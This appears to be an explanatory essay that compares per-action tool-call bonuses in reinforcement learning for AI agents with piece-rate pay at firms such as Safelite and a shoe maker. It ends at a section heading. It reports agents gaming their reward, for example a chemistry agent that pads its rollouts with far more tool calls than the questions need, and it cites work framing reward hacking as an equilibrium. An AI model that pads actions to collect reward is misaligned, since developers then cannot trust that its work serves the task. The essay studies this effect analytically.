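# Per-action bonuses in agent training and the lessons of piece-rate pay

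## Piece rates for workers and per-action bonuses for agents

A piece rate is pay per unit of output. The closest equivalent in AI training is the per-action bonus, a reward for taking a given kind of action, separate from the reward for finishing the task. A magazine that pays a freelance writer by the word, for example, pays more for every extra word, whether or not the article needs it. PyVision-Image is a model that answers questions about pictures by writing short Python programs to inspect them. In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained it with one point for a right answer and a further 0.1 for each program it ran to reach that answer. A right answer earned 1.1 points after one program and 1.5 after five.

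The same magazine may well pay its staff reporters a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, list this contrast among the facts a theory of pay should explain, and their explanation depends on the parts of a job that an employer cannot easily measure. Developers who reward a model for each action face a version of the same problem, though their reasons are rather different from an employer's reasons for paying piece rates.

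### Training a tool-using agent

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of its text as requests to outside programs, runs those programs, and feeds the results back to the model. Each request is a tool call. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

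The chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the cycle at a small scale. Its task is to answer a question, such as what the molecular weight of a named compound is. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then a tool call that looks up the compound's number in a public database. The tool server returns 612298. The model passes that number to another function in a second call, the server returns 217.06, and the model writes its answer. This attempt, from question to answer, is one rollout. The second call depends on the first having worked, because the number 612298 doesn't appear in the question. Many questions in the set need longer chains, and the software allows at most 16 turns.

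The rollout then receives a reward, which is a single number. Often this is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is right, but it can also be a process reward, which scores intermediate steps. Dariani and colleagues had a program compare the model's calls with a reference chain of correct ones. Finally, the training software changes the model's parameters slightly, counting only the text the model wrote, not what the tools returned. The cycle then repeats with new rollouts from the changed model.

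The update needs some way of telling whether a reward is high or low for the task in hand, since one point on an easy question means less than one point on a hard question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this by comparison. The model attempts the same question several times. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

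Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dariani and colleagues used groups of five. If two of the five rollouts are correct and earn 1 while the other three earn 0, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.22, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.82.

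With a plain outcome reward, every piece of text in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a useless call in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as the call that found the answer. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which the advantage at each point is the sum of the normalized rewards for the remaining steps.) If all the rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

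### The forms of the bonus

With a per-action bonus, the reward for a rollout has two parts:

R = R_outcome + b(n)

where n is the number of actions of the rewarded kind. Developers have several choices for b, with λ standing for the size of the payment:

- linear: b = λn, so that every further action pays the same;
- a single bonus for any use: b = λ if n is at least 1, and 0 otherwise;
- conditional on success: any of these forms, paid only when the answer is right;
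- capped: b = min(λn, M), which stops growing once it reaches M;
- fading: b = λₖn, where λₖ shrinks towards zero as the training step k advances.

These can be combined freely. The PyVision-Image bonus is linear and conditional on success. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) includes a trial of a single, conditional bonus of 0.1 for any response that both calls an image-cropping tool and answers correctly, however many calls it makes.

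*LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses a capped per-action bonus to train a web-search agent. The search engine is so sensitive to wording that the agent often has to rephrase its query many times. Another language model grades the answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times the grade. Each tool call adds a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward, up to a maximum of 15% at 30 calls. A partly right answer therefore earns a smaller bonus, and a wrong answer earns none.

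The differences in scale are large. For a fully correct answer the bonuses come to:

| Scheme | 1 call | 10 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: linear, if right | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*: single, if right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nong and colleagues: capped, scaled by accuracy | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.135 |

Under the linear scheme, ten calls earn as much reward as the right answer, while the capped scheme limits the total bonus for calls to 15 per cent of the reward the answer earned.

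However, training uses each rollout's advantage, not its raw reward. Imagine five rollouts that all answer correctly, with 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 calls, under the linear scheme. The average reward is 1.2. The two rollouts with one call earned 1.1, below the average, so training makes them less likely even though they were correct and used the fewest calls. Zhao and colleagues point out this effect and reduce it by generating more groups of rollouts than they need and keeping those with the widest spread of rewards. These groups tend to come from questions of medium difficulty, which produce both right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues also leave out the division by the standard deviation, a step that can undo a developer's choice of a small λ.

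A bonus can also bypass the comparison. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) added 0.1 directly to the advantage of the step where a call occurred, after the normalization. The agent received this bonus whether or not the task succeeded, but only if the call ran without error, did more than read information, and did not repeat an earlier call with the same arguments. These conditions were meant to stop the agent from collecting bonuses with repeated or idle calls.

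### Why developers pay for actions

When developers can check the final answer but still reward something else, the usual reason is that outcome rewards are sparse. The agent that Fan and colleagues trained operates desktop software, either by clicking on what it sees in screenshots or by calling text tools that do the same job in one step. A task can take 50 steps, but the outcome reward is a single number at the end, +1 or −1, which doesn't show which steps deserved the credit.

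The problem is harder when the model rarely makes the call at all, because this kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some rollout. Before training, the stronger of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested called a tool on 55 of 309 tasks, although tools could have helped on 230. It never called one in the VLC media player, where tools applied to 16 of 17 tasks. Training on the outcome alone did not raise accuracy on tasks outside the training set under any of the settings they tried. In their view, this was partly because training could not reinforce successful calls that the model never made.

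*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a milder case. In pilot runs, the model soon learned to write valid calls but was much slower to learn which tools to pick. The main score, given for completing all the required steps in order, was too sparse for the model to learn from consistently. The remedy was an extra reward for calling tools whose names appear in a reference solution.

Developers also add bonuses because tool use can shrink during training. Zhao and colleagues use the term interaction collapse for a model's drift towards short answers with few or no calls, and they blame the incentives rather than the tools. But a drop in calls can also mean that the model no longer needs the tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that under standard training of a visual agent, tool use fell towards zero while accuracy rose. A model that manages without a tool saves some computation,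 so a bonus that restores the calls is justified only if it improves accuracy.

The bonus led the desktop agent to call tools more often but did not teach it to use them effectively. Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent called a tool rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but accuracy on held-out spreadsheet tool tasks did not change. Fan and colleagues found that 98 to 100 per cent of the calls ran without error, yet none of 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls and none of 16 format conversions achieved what the task needed. A find-and-replace call returned a success status even when its search pattern matched nothing. These results come from one run of one small model, so the exact figures may not generalize.

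Researchers disagree over whether to give the bonus only when the answer is right. Nong and colleagues support this condition because an agent rewarded for every call, whether or not its answer is right, could raise its reward just by making more calls. *FaithEyes* (2026) argues against it, based on an experiment with a model that writes code to process images. When the tool reward depended on a correct answer, the average number of calls dropped sharply towards zero and did not recover, and more of the remaining calls failed to run. The paper's explanation is that good tool use earns nothing on questions the model cannot yet answer, so the reward does not reinforce writing code that runs.

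These findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues also gave a bonus only for right answers, yet the number of calls went up. Their bonus grew with each call, whereas the *FaithEyes* reward depended on the proportion of calls that helped, which gives no incentive to make more calls. This is only a likely explanation, because the models and tasks also differed. It suggests that the effect of requiring a right answer can't be judged without considering what quantity the bonus rewards.

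*ToolVision* (2026) states that outcome rewards alone suppress the exploration of tools, while bonuses given regardless of the question encourage calls that are valid but ineffective. Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model as well as the question, since a stronger model may read directly from an image what a weaker one needs a tool to find.

### How firms pay

Employers can choose from several pay schemes. Under a piece rate, pay depends on the individual worker's output. Under a time rate, the firm pays by the hour and relies on supervision and the threat of dismissal to keep up the pace. An output quota rewards workers for reaching a required amount or penalizes them for missing it. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* (Helper, Kleiner and Wang, 2010) defines gain-sharing as a time rate plus a bonus, usually small, that depends on the productivity of the whole plant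 or work group.

The schemes differ in how much a worker earns for one more unit. A piece-rate worker earns the full rate for it. A worker on a time rate earns nothing extra, and a worker under gain-sharing earns a fraction, because the bonus is split among the group. Under a quota, a worker may earn a great deal for the unit that reaches the target and nothing for the next one.

Several of the bonuses for agents have close counterparts in pay schemes for workers. A single bonus for any use works like a quota of one call. The LexiHorizon bonus is a piece rate that stops at the thirtieth piece. An outcome reward under GRPO partly resembles gain-sharing, because every step of the rollout is credited with the result regardless of what it contributed. Fan and colleagues divide the outcome part of the advantage by the number of steps, much as a plant divides its bonus by the number of workers,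 so each step's share is very small in a long task. A per-action bonus, like a piece rate, restores a strong individual incentive.

According to figures that Helper and colleagues collect, most American factory workers earned piece rates in the late nineteenth century. By the 1980s 14 per cent of manufacturing employees did, and by 2003 fewer than 5 per cent of workers did. Assembly lines are part of the reason, because a manager can spot a slow worker from the unfinished goods piling up at one station and has less need to use pay to keep up the speed. Helper and colleagues attribute most of the later decline to firms putting more weight on quality, frequent new products and making exactly the quantity ordered.

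### The multitask argument

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the standard explanation of why the need for quality counts against a piece rate, even though a firm could in principle pay for quantity and ask for quality as well. Their argument leads to a stronger conclusion than one might expect.

In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor, who divides attention between two kinds of work. An amount t₁ goes to courtesy, care over detail and helpful advice, which nobody can measure. An amount t₂ goes to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure at least roughly. The homeowner pays a fixed sum β plus α times measured performance.

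The model then makes three assumptions. First, the contractor's cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total time, not on how it is divided. Second, the contractor does not dislike all work and will do a certain amount, t̄, without a bonus, dividing it however the homeowner asks. Third, the value of the job, B(t₁, t₂), rises with both kinds of attention but is zero if t₁ is zero, so a punctual job done with no care is worthless.

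If α is positive, however small, the contractor earns more by moving an hour from careful work to fast work, and the fast work is no harder. The contractor moves every hour, so t₁ falls to zero and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either activity, works the amount t̄, and splits it as the homeowner wishes, so the job has some value. A negative α would only penalize punctuality, and also does worse than zero. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no incentive pay. This holds even when the contractor does not mind risk, so it does not depend on the older argument that incentive pay exposes workers to bad luck.

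The all-or-nothing result comes from treating the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, with teachers as the example. Let activity 1 be the teaching of basic skills, which tests measure, and activity 2 the teaching of higher-order thinking, which they do not. If the teacher would do some of each anyway, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

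α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured activities. The doubled subscripts on C describe how the cost of effort on one activity changes with effort on the same activity or the other, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the test. In the numerator, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of something worth 8 an hour, the numerator is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces a full hour of something worth 12, the numerator is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school would do best to discourage the measured activity. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for paying on test results gets stronger.

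An employer who can inspect quality may keep the piece rate instead of weakening incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully. An employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the remaining tasks to another with weak ones.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems, treating the model as the agent whose effort shifts towards whatever the evaluation measures. The argument fits in part, because a rollout has a limited number of turns and a turn used for a rewarded call is not available for anything else. But two of the assumptions look different in training. The contractor does a fair amount of careful work without a bonus, whereas a model may never produce a useful tool call unless something in training brings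 it about, which weakens the case for giving no bonus. The developer can also usually check the finished task on training questions, which the homeowner cannot do. The per-action bonus then serves mainly to start learning or speed it up, and the developer has less reason to keep it once the agent uses the tool well.

Paying by the unit can lead to padding or quality erosion, which call for different checks. Padding is output or action added because it is rewarded, not because it serves the task. The freelance writer pads by stretching 800 words to 1,200. The chemistry agent, whose reward did not penalize extra calls, averaged 18.33 calls on questions that needed 3.15. Quality erosion is a decline in whatever the scheme does not reward, as when the writer keeps to 800 words but stops checking facts. Counting words or calls can reveal padding, but someone has to examine the work itself to find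 erosion.

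## An auto glass firm that adopted piece rates and shoe makers that dropped them

In the early 1990s Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, set up a computer system to direct customers' calls, windshields and repair vans across its branches. It also counted how many pieces of glass each installer fitted. The average was 2.5 a day, although fitting a windshield usually took less than an hour. Hall, Lazear and Madigan (2000) report in *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* that managers blamed this partly on low effort, and one complained that installers spent too much time playing pinochle. Other causes were outside the installers' control. The warehouse supplied the wrong part on 10 to 20 per cent of jobs, some customers were not where they had said they would be, and some dispatchers divided jobs evenly instead of giving more to the fastest installers.

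Safelite's executives decided to replace the hourly wage with a piece rate. An installer would earn about $20 for each piece of glass installed, plus smaller sums for repairing windshields and selling wipers. A worksheet for staff showed a sample week in which an installer who fitted five pieces of glass a day, with some extras, would earn $608.96, or $15.22 an hour. Experienced installers were then making $10 to $12 an hour.

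The executives found it harder to decide what to pay in a slow week. Their first plan guaranteed the old hourly wage for twelve weeks and then cut the guarantee by about 30 per cent. District managers warned that installers would leave, since they could easily find work at rival shops. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) puts the guarantee that Safelite adopted at about $11 an hour, close to the old wage. Each week an installer received the guarantee or the piece-rate earnings, whichever was larger.

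At $20 apiece, an installer needed to fit 4.4 pieces of glass in an eight-hour day to beat the guarantee, or somewhat fewer with repairs and sales, and many fell short. An installer well below the threshold added nothing to the week's pay by fitting one more windshield, so the scheme rewarded extra work only from people near or above the threshold.

### Faster work and different workers

Before the change, an installer had to meet a minimum standard to keep the job but earned nothing by exceeding it. In Lazear's model everyone therefore produces the minimum. Under a piece rate of b per unit, a worker of ability A keeps adding output e until

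C′(e)/A = b

where C′(e)/A is what one more unit costs that worker in effort. If C(e) is e²/2, for example, the worker produces bA units, so someone with twice the ability produces twice as much and earns more for it. Able workers now have a better reason to join the firm or stay, while the guarantee leaves the least able about where they were. The model predicts higher average output and a wider gap between fast and slow workers, partly because the workforce itself becomes more able.

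Safelite moved its installers from hourly pay to piece rates in stages during 1994 and 1995. Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 of them over 19 months, and most had worked under both schemes. Installers averaged 2.69 pieces of glass a day on hourly pay and 3.23 on piece rates, a raw difference of 20 per cent.

Weather and the amount people drive also affect how much glass breaks, so Lazear held the month and year constant. The gain was then 0.36 in natural logarithms. When he added a separate constant for each installer, to compare each person only with their own output under the other scheme, the gain fell to 0.20. That 0.20, about five ninths of the total, comes from the same people working faster. Most of the rest reflects a change in who worked at Safelite, although Lazear allows that the order in which the company introduced the scheme may explain some of it.

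The working paper and the published article give different percentages for nearly the same result. In the working paper, Lazear read log differences of 0.36 and 0.20 directly as gains of 36 and 20 per cent. But a log difference of d is a proportional change of exp(d) − 1, so the gains were 43 and 22 per cent. The published version, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), reports a 44 per cent rise in output per worker, which corresponds to a log difference of about 0.365. According to Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021), a column on his career, about half of the published gain came from greater effort and half from a more productive workforce. The split in the working paper is roughly the same.

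Resignations and dismissals were consistent with the scheme changing who worked at the firm. The share of installers leaving each month rose by about 0.7 percentage points, a fifth of the usual rate, but did not rise among the most productive. In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2007) used the same data to study new recruits. Those who joined on piece rates fitted about 2.1 windshields a day in their first month, compared with 1.3 to 1.8, depending on the sample, for those who joined on hourly pay. Some of that gap reflects effort, since piece rates also gave newcomers more reason to work quickly.

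How far to trust the split depends partly on the order of the rollout. Shaw and Lazear call the rollout gradual and random, but according to the working paper, lower-wage areas came first. If those areas differed in other ways, the 44 per cent figure could partly reflect those differences. Comparing each installer with himself is safer, and Shaw and Lazear's version of that comparison gives a similar result, a gain of 18 per cent.

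A burst of effort prompted by novelty is an unlikely explanation. The gain grew with time on the scheme, from 0.29 in logarithms at the start to 0.55 after a year. (This comparison did not hold the individual constant, so it mixes faster work with the departure of slower workers.)

Both the installers and the firm gained from the change. An individual installer's daily pay rose by about 10 per cent, roughly half of the gain from working faster. The labour cost of each piece of glass was $44.48 under hourly pay and $35.23 under piece rates, though this overstates the saving because lower-wage areas switched first. Lazear reports in the published article that profits also rose. Safelite had already bought its tracking system to control stock and shorten delays, so it avoided an expense that would deter many firms.

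### Who paid for a broken windshield

Someone who earns $20 per windshield has a reason to hurry, and a hurried installation can break the glass. According to Lazear, Safelite dealt with this by requiring an installer whose windshield broke to fit a new one in unpaid time and pay the company for the glass. The company gave that installer no paying jobs until the repair was done.

Suppose the glass costs $100 and refitting it takes time in which the installer could have earned $20. A defect then costs the installer $120. If rushing raises the chance of a defect by five percentage points, it adds an expected cost of $6 a job, so it makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than that. The piece rate still rewards speed, but the rule makes pay depend on quality too, so quality is no longer an unrewarded part of the job in the sense of the multitask argument.

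Such a rule requires the company to know who caused the defect. At Safelite one installer fitted each windshield, the computer system recorded who it was, and most faults showed up quickly as broken glass. A leak that appeared months later would have been harder to trace, because a road accident or another repair could have caused it.

Lazear also describes an arrangement that relied on pressure from co-workers. When a customer reported a defect, the company picked an installer at random from the same shop to redo the job without pay. Everyone in the shop knew who had done the original work, and an installer whose jobs often failed came under pressure to improve or resign. The direct financial penalty was much weaker than under the other rule, because in a shop of ten an installer would have to redo only about one in ten of his own failures.

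It is unclear how well this protected quality. The working paper gives no defect rates from before or after the change. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, list the published Safelite study among several that found similar quality under piece rates and flat pay. They suggest that such findings may be common because economists can usually study quality only where good records exist, and managers with the same records can make pay depend on quality. Piece rates may therefore do the least harm at the firms that are easiest to study.

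### A shoe maker gives up piece rates

Safelite filed for bankruptcy protection in 2000. *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers* (Freeman and Kleiner, 2005) mentions this as a reminder that a change in pay cannot by itself keep a firm solvent. The paper studies a company that, unlike Safelite, dropped piece rates. Big Foot, a pseudonym, made work shoes and boots in two unionized plants in the American Midwest, where workers in separate departments cut, stitched, shaped and finished the shoes. Each worker earned a base rate plus a payment for each piece. By 1991 most were making about $20 an hour, nearly twice what similar labour cost in the area.

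Big Foot had let many of its piece rates go out of date. When a new machine or a shortcut makes an operation easier, workers produce more pieces and keep the gain until an engineer times the job again and lowers the rate, and workers are likely to dispute the new timing. Because of the outdated rates, some jobs paid very well for ordinary effort while others paid badly. The best-paid workers in a job earned 30 to 40 per cent more than the average, and the worst-paid earned 30 to 40 per cent less.

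Frequent updating has a drawback too. Freeman and Kleiner write the firm's adjustment as

ΔS* = λ(S₋₁ − S*₋₁)

where S is what the worker produces, S* is the base output above which extra pay begins, the subscript −1 marks the previous period, and λ is the speed of adjustment. Take a base of 100 pieces and a worker who can make 120. If λ is 0, the worker collects extra pay for 20 pieces in every period. If λ is 1, the base moves up to 120 and the extra pay disappears. The worker does better to make fewer than 120 in the first place and to keep any shortcut secret.

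The switch produced some evidence that workers had been holding back. Big Foot promised its current workers an hourly wage based on their piece-rate earnings over the 26 weeks before their department switched. Higher output in those weeks meant higher pay for as long as they stayed, and output rose 12 to 14 per cent above its usual level. Freeman and Kleiner cannot tell whether workers no longer feared a rate cut or were making a temporary effort to secure a higher wage. Managers treated the higher pace as normal when planning production, and then had to schedule up to ten hours of overtime a week when output fell.

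Piece rates had raised other costs as well:

- **Stock.** Workers wanted material at hand so that they never had to wait. Leather lay in piles on the factory floor, half-finished shoes stood on racks, and about a quarter of production workers did nothing but move things around.
- **Supervision.** Each plant employed inspectors to check the work between stages.
- **Injuries.** Workers took risks in order to keep up their speed.
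- **New styles.** Every new shoe needed new rates, which discouraged the firm from adding styles even though its customers wanted more choice.

Between 1990 and 1994 Big Foot introduced time rates together with continuous flow production, in which workers learn several operations and little stock builds up between stages. Productivity fell by 3 to 6 per cent in the main estimates, which compare monthly output at the two plants with what the firm's engineers had planned. But revenue per shoe, minus labour and material costs, rose by about 30 per cent.

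To see where the money came from, Freeman and Kleiner estimated what 1996 would have looked like if the firm had kept piece rates:

| 1996, $ million | Actual, on time rates | Estimated, on piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 135.1 | 137.6 |
| Labour | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Materials | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| Insurance for injured workers | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surplus | 64.7 | 56.2 |

Under piece rates, Big Foot would have brought in $8.1 million from extra shoes but lost $5.6 million by offering fewer styles. It went from offering 106 styles in 1985 to 187 in 1996, and was introducing 13 a year, up from six. The largest saving from dropping piece rates, about $6 million, was in materials. Workers spoiled less leather once they were no longer paid for speed, and the firm stopped keeping piles of it on the floor. The $6 million figure assumes that materials would have stayed at their 1989 share of revenue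 under piece rates, which is hard to check.

Some of the savings had little to do with incentives. About $2.1 million of the difference in labour costs came from paying new recruits a much lower hourly wage than existing workers. Big Foot also started a new safety programme, and a third of its supervisors took early retirement. Freeman and Kleiner accept that they cannot isolate the effect of the pay scheme, but argue that the combined effect is the one that matters because the firm never intended to change only its pay scheme.

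After Big Foot dropped piece rates, more of its shoes fell short of the standard for full-price sale, and the company sold them to wholesalers as factory seconds. Defects rose even though workers no longer had to rush. Freeman and Kleiner blame the learning period for new production lines. Making many more styles may well have caused more errors than ending piece rates prevented. The rise in profits therefore did not come from workers making fewer faulty shoes.

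Big Foot was one of the last large American shoe makers to switch from piece rates to time rates. Before the Second World War almost 90 per cent of the industry's workers earned piece rates, but by 1997 more than three quarters earned mainly time rates. When Freeman and Kleiner telephoned the major firms, those still using piece rates mostly made specialty shoes or made shoes almost entirely by hand. Census records from 1967 to 1992 show that plants with high labour costs or many non-production staff were more likely to close. Plants that pay piece rates tend to have both features, but the census did not record how plants paid their workers. High labour costs would have made a plant vulnerable to cheap imports under any pay scheme, so the records are weak evidence that piece rates contributed to the closures.

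### Time rates and gain-sharing

Helper and colleagues returned to Big Foot and compared it with Small Parts, their name for a maker of switches and other car parts. Small Parts had once made simple components to its customers' drawings. By the late 1990s it designed most of its own products, modified about 50 of them a year and kept much less stock.

Piece rates made it harder to introduce new products. Workers who moved to an unfamiliar part earned less until they learned the shortcuts, and the company's controller recalled that employees did not want the work. Management could set a generous rate to persuade them, but then it might overpay for years. Although the plant had no union, setting each rate still took a long negotiation.

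Piece rates also made it harder to get an exact quantity of parts, which matters to a firm that keeps little stock because surplus parts may become worthless at the next design change. A manager who pays time rates can simply order 400 parts, but one who pays piece rates has to choose a rate at which workers will decide to make 400. That requires estimating how hard they find the job, and each new design makes the estimate less reliable.

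The model in Helper and colleagues' paper also implies that piece rates can cost more for the same output. Suppose the first piece costs a worker $1 in effort and the second costs $2. An employer who can order two pieces needs to pay only $3 in total. An employer paying a piece rate must offer $2 per piece to get the second one made, so it pays $4 for both. The $1 saving from ordering the pieces depends on the employer being able to observe output and hold pay down to the cost of effort, which not every workforce would accept.

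A firm could pay only for good pieces, as Safelite did, but Helper and colleagues give two reasons why this works badly when standards are high and people depend on one another's work. First, because pay is at stake, workers and managers put their energy into assigning or avoiding blame for a fault instead of finding its cause. Second, workers lose piece-rate income when they stop to suggest an improvement, even though the person at the machine is often the first to see what is going wrong.

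Small Parts replaced its individual machines with cells of six to eight workers, who passed each part directly to the next person. Managers worried that a plain hourly wage would give workers too little reason to prevent defects or waste, so they added a gain-sharing bonus. At first the bonus pool depended on productivity, defect rates and customer satisfaction across the plant. Most production workers who had been on piece rates took a substantial pay cut, though they also reported working less hard.

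Helper and colleagues found that, adjusted for the number of workers, output fell after both changes, while material costs fell and profits rose. They report that profit per employee rose 18 per cent at Big Foot and 21 per cent at the Small Parts plant in Boston. These figures are logarithms read as percentages, as in Lazear's working paper, and convert to about 20 and 23 per cent. The Boston figure is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size.

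The estimates of lost output are less certain. Helper and colleagues estimate that output at Big Foot fell by about 18 per cent, while the earlier study put the fall at 6 per cent at most. The earlier study measured output against the engineers' plans. Helper and colleagues left the plans out of that calculation and let the trend change after the switch. In Boston, production nearly tripled over the period as the workforce almost doubled, so the estimated fall depends heavily on how the calculation treats growth.

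Helper and colleagues also give mixed evidence on whether time rates helped Big Foot produce the exact quantities it planned. They report that the gap between planned and actual output narrowed significantly after the change. Yet their averages show the firm about 20 pairs of shoes a day short of its plan under piece rates and about 160 short under time rates. Output may still have been more erratic under piece rates, because large misses in both directions can cancel out in an average.

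Four Small Parts plants offer a rough comparison of gain-sharing and time rates. Boston moved from piece rates to gain-sharing and a Florida plant moved from time rates to gain-sharing, while an Ohio plant stayed on time rates and a British plant stayed on piece rates. Log profits per employee were 0.39 higher under gain-sharing and 0.34 higher under time rates than under piece rates, but the time-rate estimate is too imprecise for the small difference between the two to mean much. There were some hints in a staff survey that people who joined after the switch to gain-sharing talked more with co-workers about work problems and made more suggestions, but most of these differences were not statistically significant.

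The case for dropping individual piece rates at these firms is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. Profits rose under a plain hourly wage at one company and under a group bonus at the other, and both companies reorganized production when they changed their pay systems.

### Where piece rates paid

The three cases suggest that piece rates raise profits when the units of output are alike, each unit is one person's work, and the firm can trace a fault to that person. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Lazear warned that Safelite was an especially favourable case. But the pattern explains why the same kind of incentive raised profits at one firm and held them back at the others.

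In its worksheet, Safelite counted every windshield as the same amount of work, so it did not need a new rate for each new car model. Big Foot and Small Parts kept changing what they made, and each time they had to decide again how much to pay per piece.

Safelite's installers also had little opportunity to pad their output. Each windshield they fitted was for a customer's order, so they could not earn another $20 by installing glass nobody had requested. Big Foot's workers could keep making shoes ahead of demand, and the company rented or bought space to store them. An agent that earns a bonus for each tool call is more like Big Foot's workers, because it can make another call whether or not the task needs one.

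The firms also differed in what they counted as a piece. Safelite paid for a finished job that the customer could judge, so its piece rate was more like an outcome reward than a per-action bonus. Big Foot paid for single operations, and a well-cut piece of leather is worth little if someone spoils the shoe at the next stage. At Small Parts, any of several workers, a machine or the design might have caused a faulty switch. Under a rule like Safelite's, people there would have argued about who should pay. Gain-sharing avoided this by rewarding the whole plant for fewer defects.

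## Quantity bonuses and quality checks in field experiments

Safelite could charge an installer for a broken windshield because it knew who had fitted it. Many employers know how much each worker produces but not how well, and according to the multitask argument, quantity bonuses should do the most harm in these workplaces. Researchers can record quality themselves, but workers who see an inspector are likely to take more care.

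In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by hiring inspectors without telling the workers. They found that factory workers who earned a bonus for quantity gave up some quality to get it. The effect was statistically significant only among workers whose base pay was a flat wage.

### A quantity bonus when nobody seems to be checking

The experiment ran between 2009 and 2012 in five factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing wall clocks or winding metal thread for clock parts. Managers counted each worker's output. But they inspected at most 5 per cent of the units and kept no record of who had made a faulty one, so careless workers ran almost no risk of being caught.

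The effect sizes come from an earlier draft of the paper, which Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) circulated under the same title. Sessions usually lasted three days. On the first day the researchers recorded normal output. On the second, a random half of workers received a letter offering a bonus, and the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The two halves then swapped. A worker who made x units in an hour, against a target of y, earned a bonus of α(x − y) if x was above y and no bonus otherwise. The target averaged 24 per cent above normal output, and workers had reached it in about 12 per cent of their normal hours. In one session, where an average worker earned 60 to 65 yuan a day, the bonus added about 25 yuan.

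The hidden inspectors examined every unit, either in a separate room or when the workers were off duty, and recorded each person's mistakes hour by hour. Someone packing an alarm, for example, had to fit a circuit into its shell, attach a label, brush some parts, fold the instructions and put everything in a box, and could make a mistake at any step. The defect rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number the worker could have made.

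The 2015 draft reports these changes, in per cent:

| | All workers | Flat base wage | Piece-rate base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: encouraging letter against normal hours | +9.4 | +21.1 | +1.2 (not significant) |
| Output: bonus against normal hours | +25.6 | +50.1 | +4.9 |
| Output: bonus against encouraging letter | +16.2 | +29.0 | +3.7 |
| Defects: bonus against encouraging letter | +72.4 | +97.0 | not significant |

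In the first draft, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) compared the bonus with normal hours and reported a 25.6 per cent rise in output and a 61.3 per cent rise in defects. The later comparison, with the letter, better isolates the effect of the bonus, because some of the extra output came from the attention that any letter brought.

Defects rose when workers were paid for working faster, but faster work did not have to mean lower quality. The encouraging letter raised output by about 9 per cent without a significant change in defects, in a calculation that compared each worker only with her own record.

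The figure of 72.4 per cent is easy to misread because it comes from a calculation with logarithms. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and because zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added 0.0000001 to every rate. On this scale, a move from no defects to a rate of 1 per cent counts as 11.5, while a doubling from 1 to 2 per cent counts as 0.69. The result therefore depends heavily on how often workers went from an hour with no defects to an hour with some. The average defect rate was 0.9 per cent in normal hours, 1.2 per cent after the encouraging letter and 1.6 per cent under the bonus. The bonus thus raised the average rate by about a third compared with the letter, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues do report the same pattern when they use the plain defect rate, so the direction of the effect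 is more secure than its size.

The factories may still have benefited, since output minus defects rose in every version of the calculation. If a worker has five chances to make a mistake on each unit, a defect rate of 1.2 per cent means 6 mistakes in 100 units and a rate of 1.6 per cent means 8. Two more mistakes per 100 units may be acceptable in exchange for 16 per cent more output if the mistakes are badly folded leaflets, but not if they are alarms that fail to sound. The experiment did not measure profit, and each worker had the bonus for only about a day.

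### Why the bonus did less to workers already on piece rates

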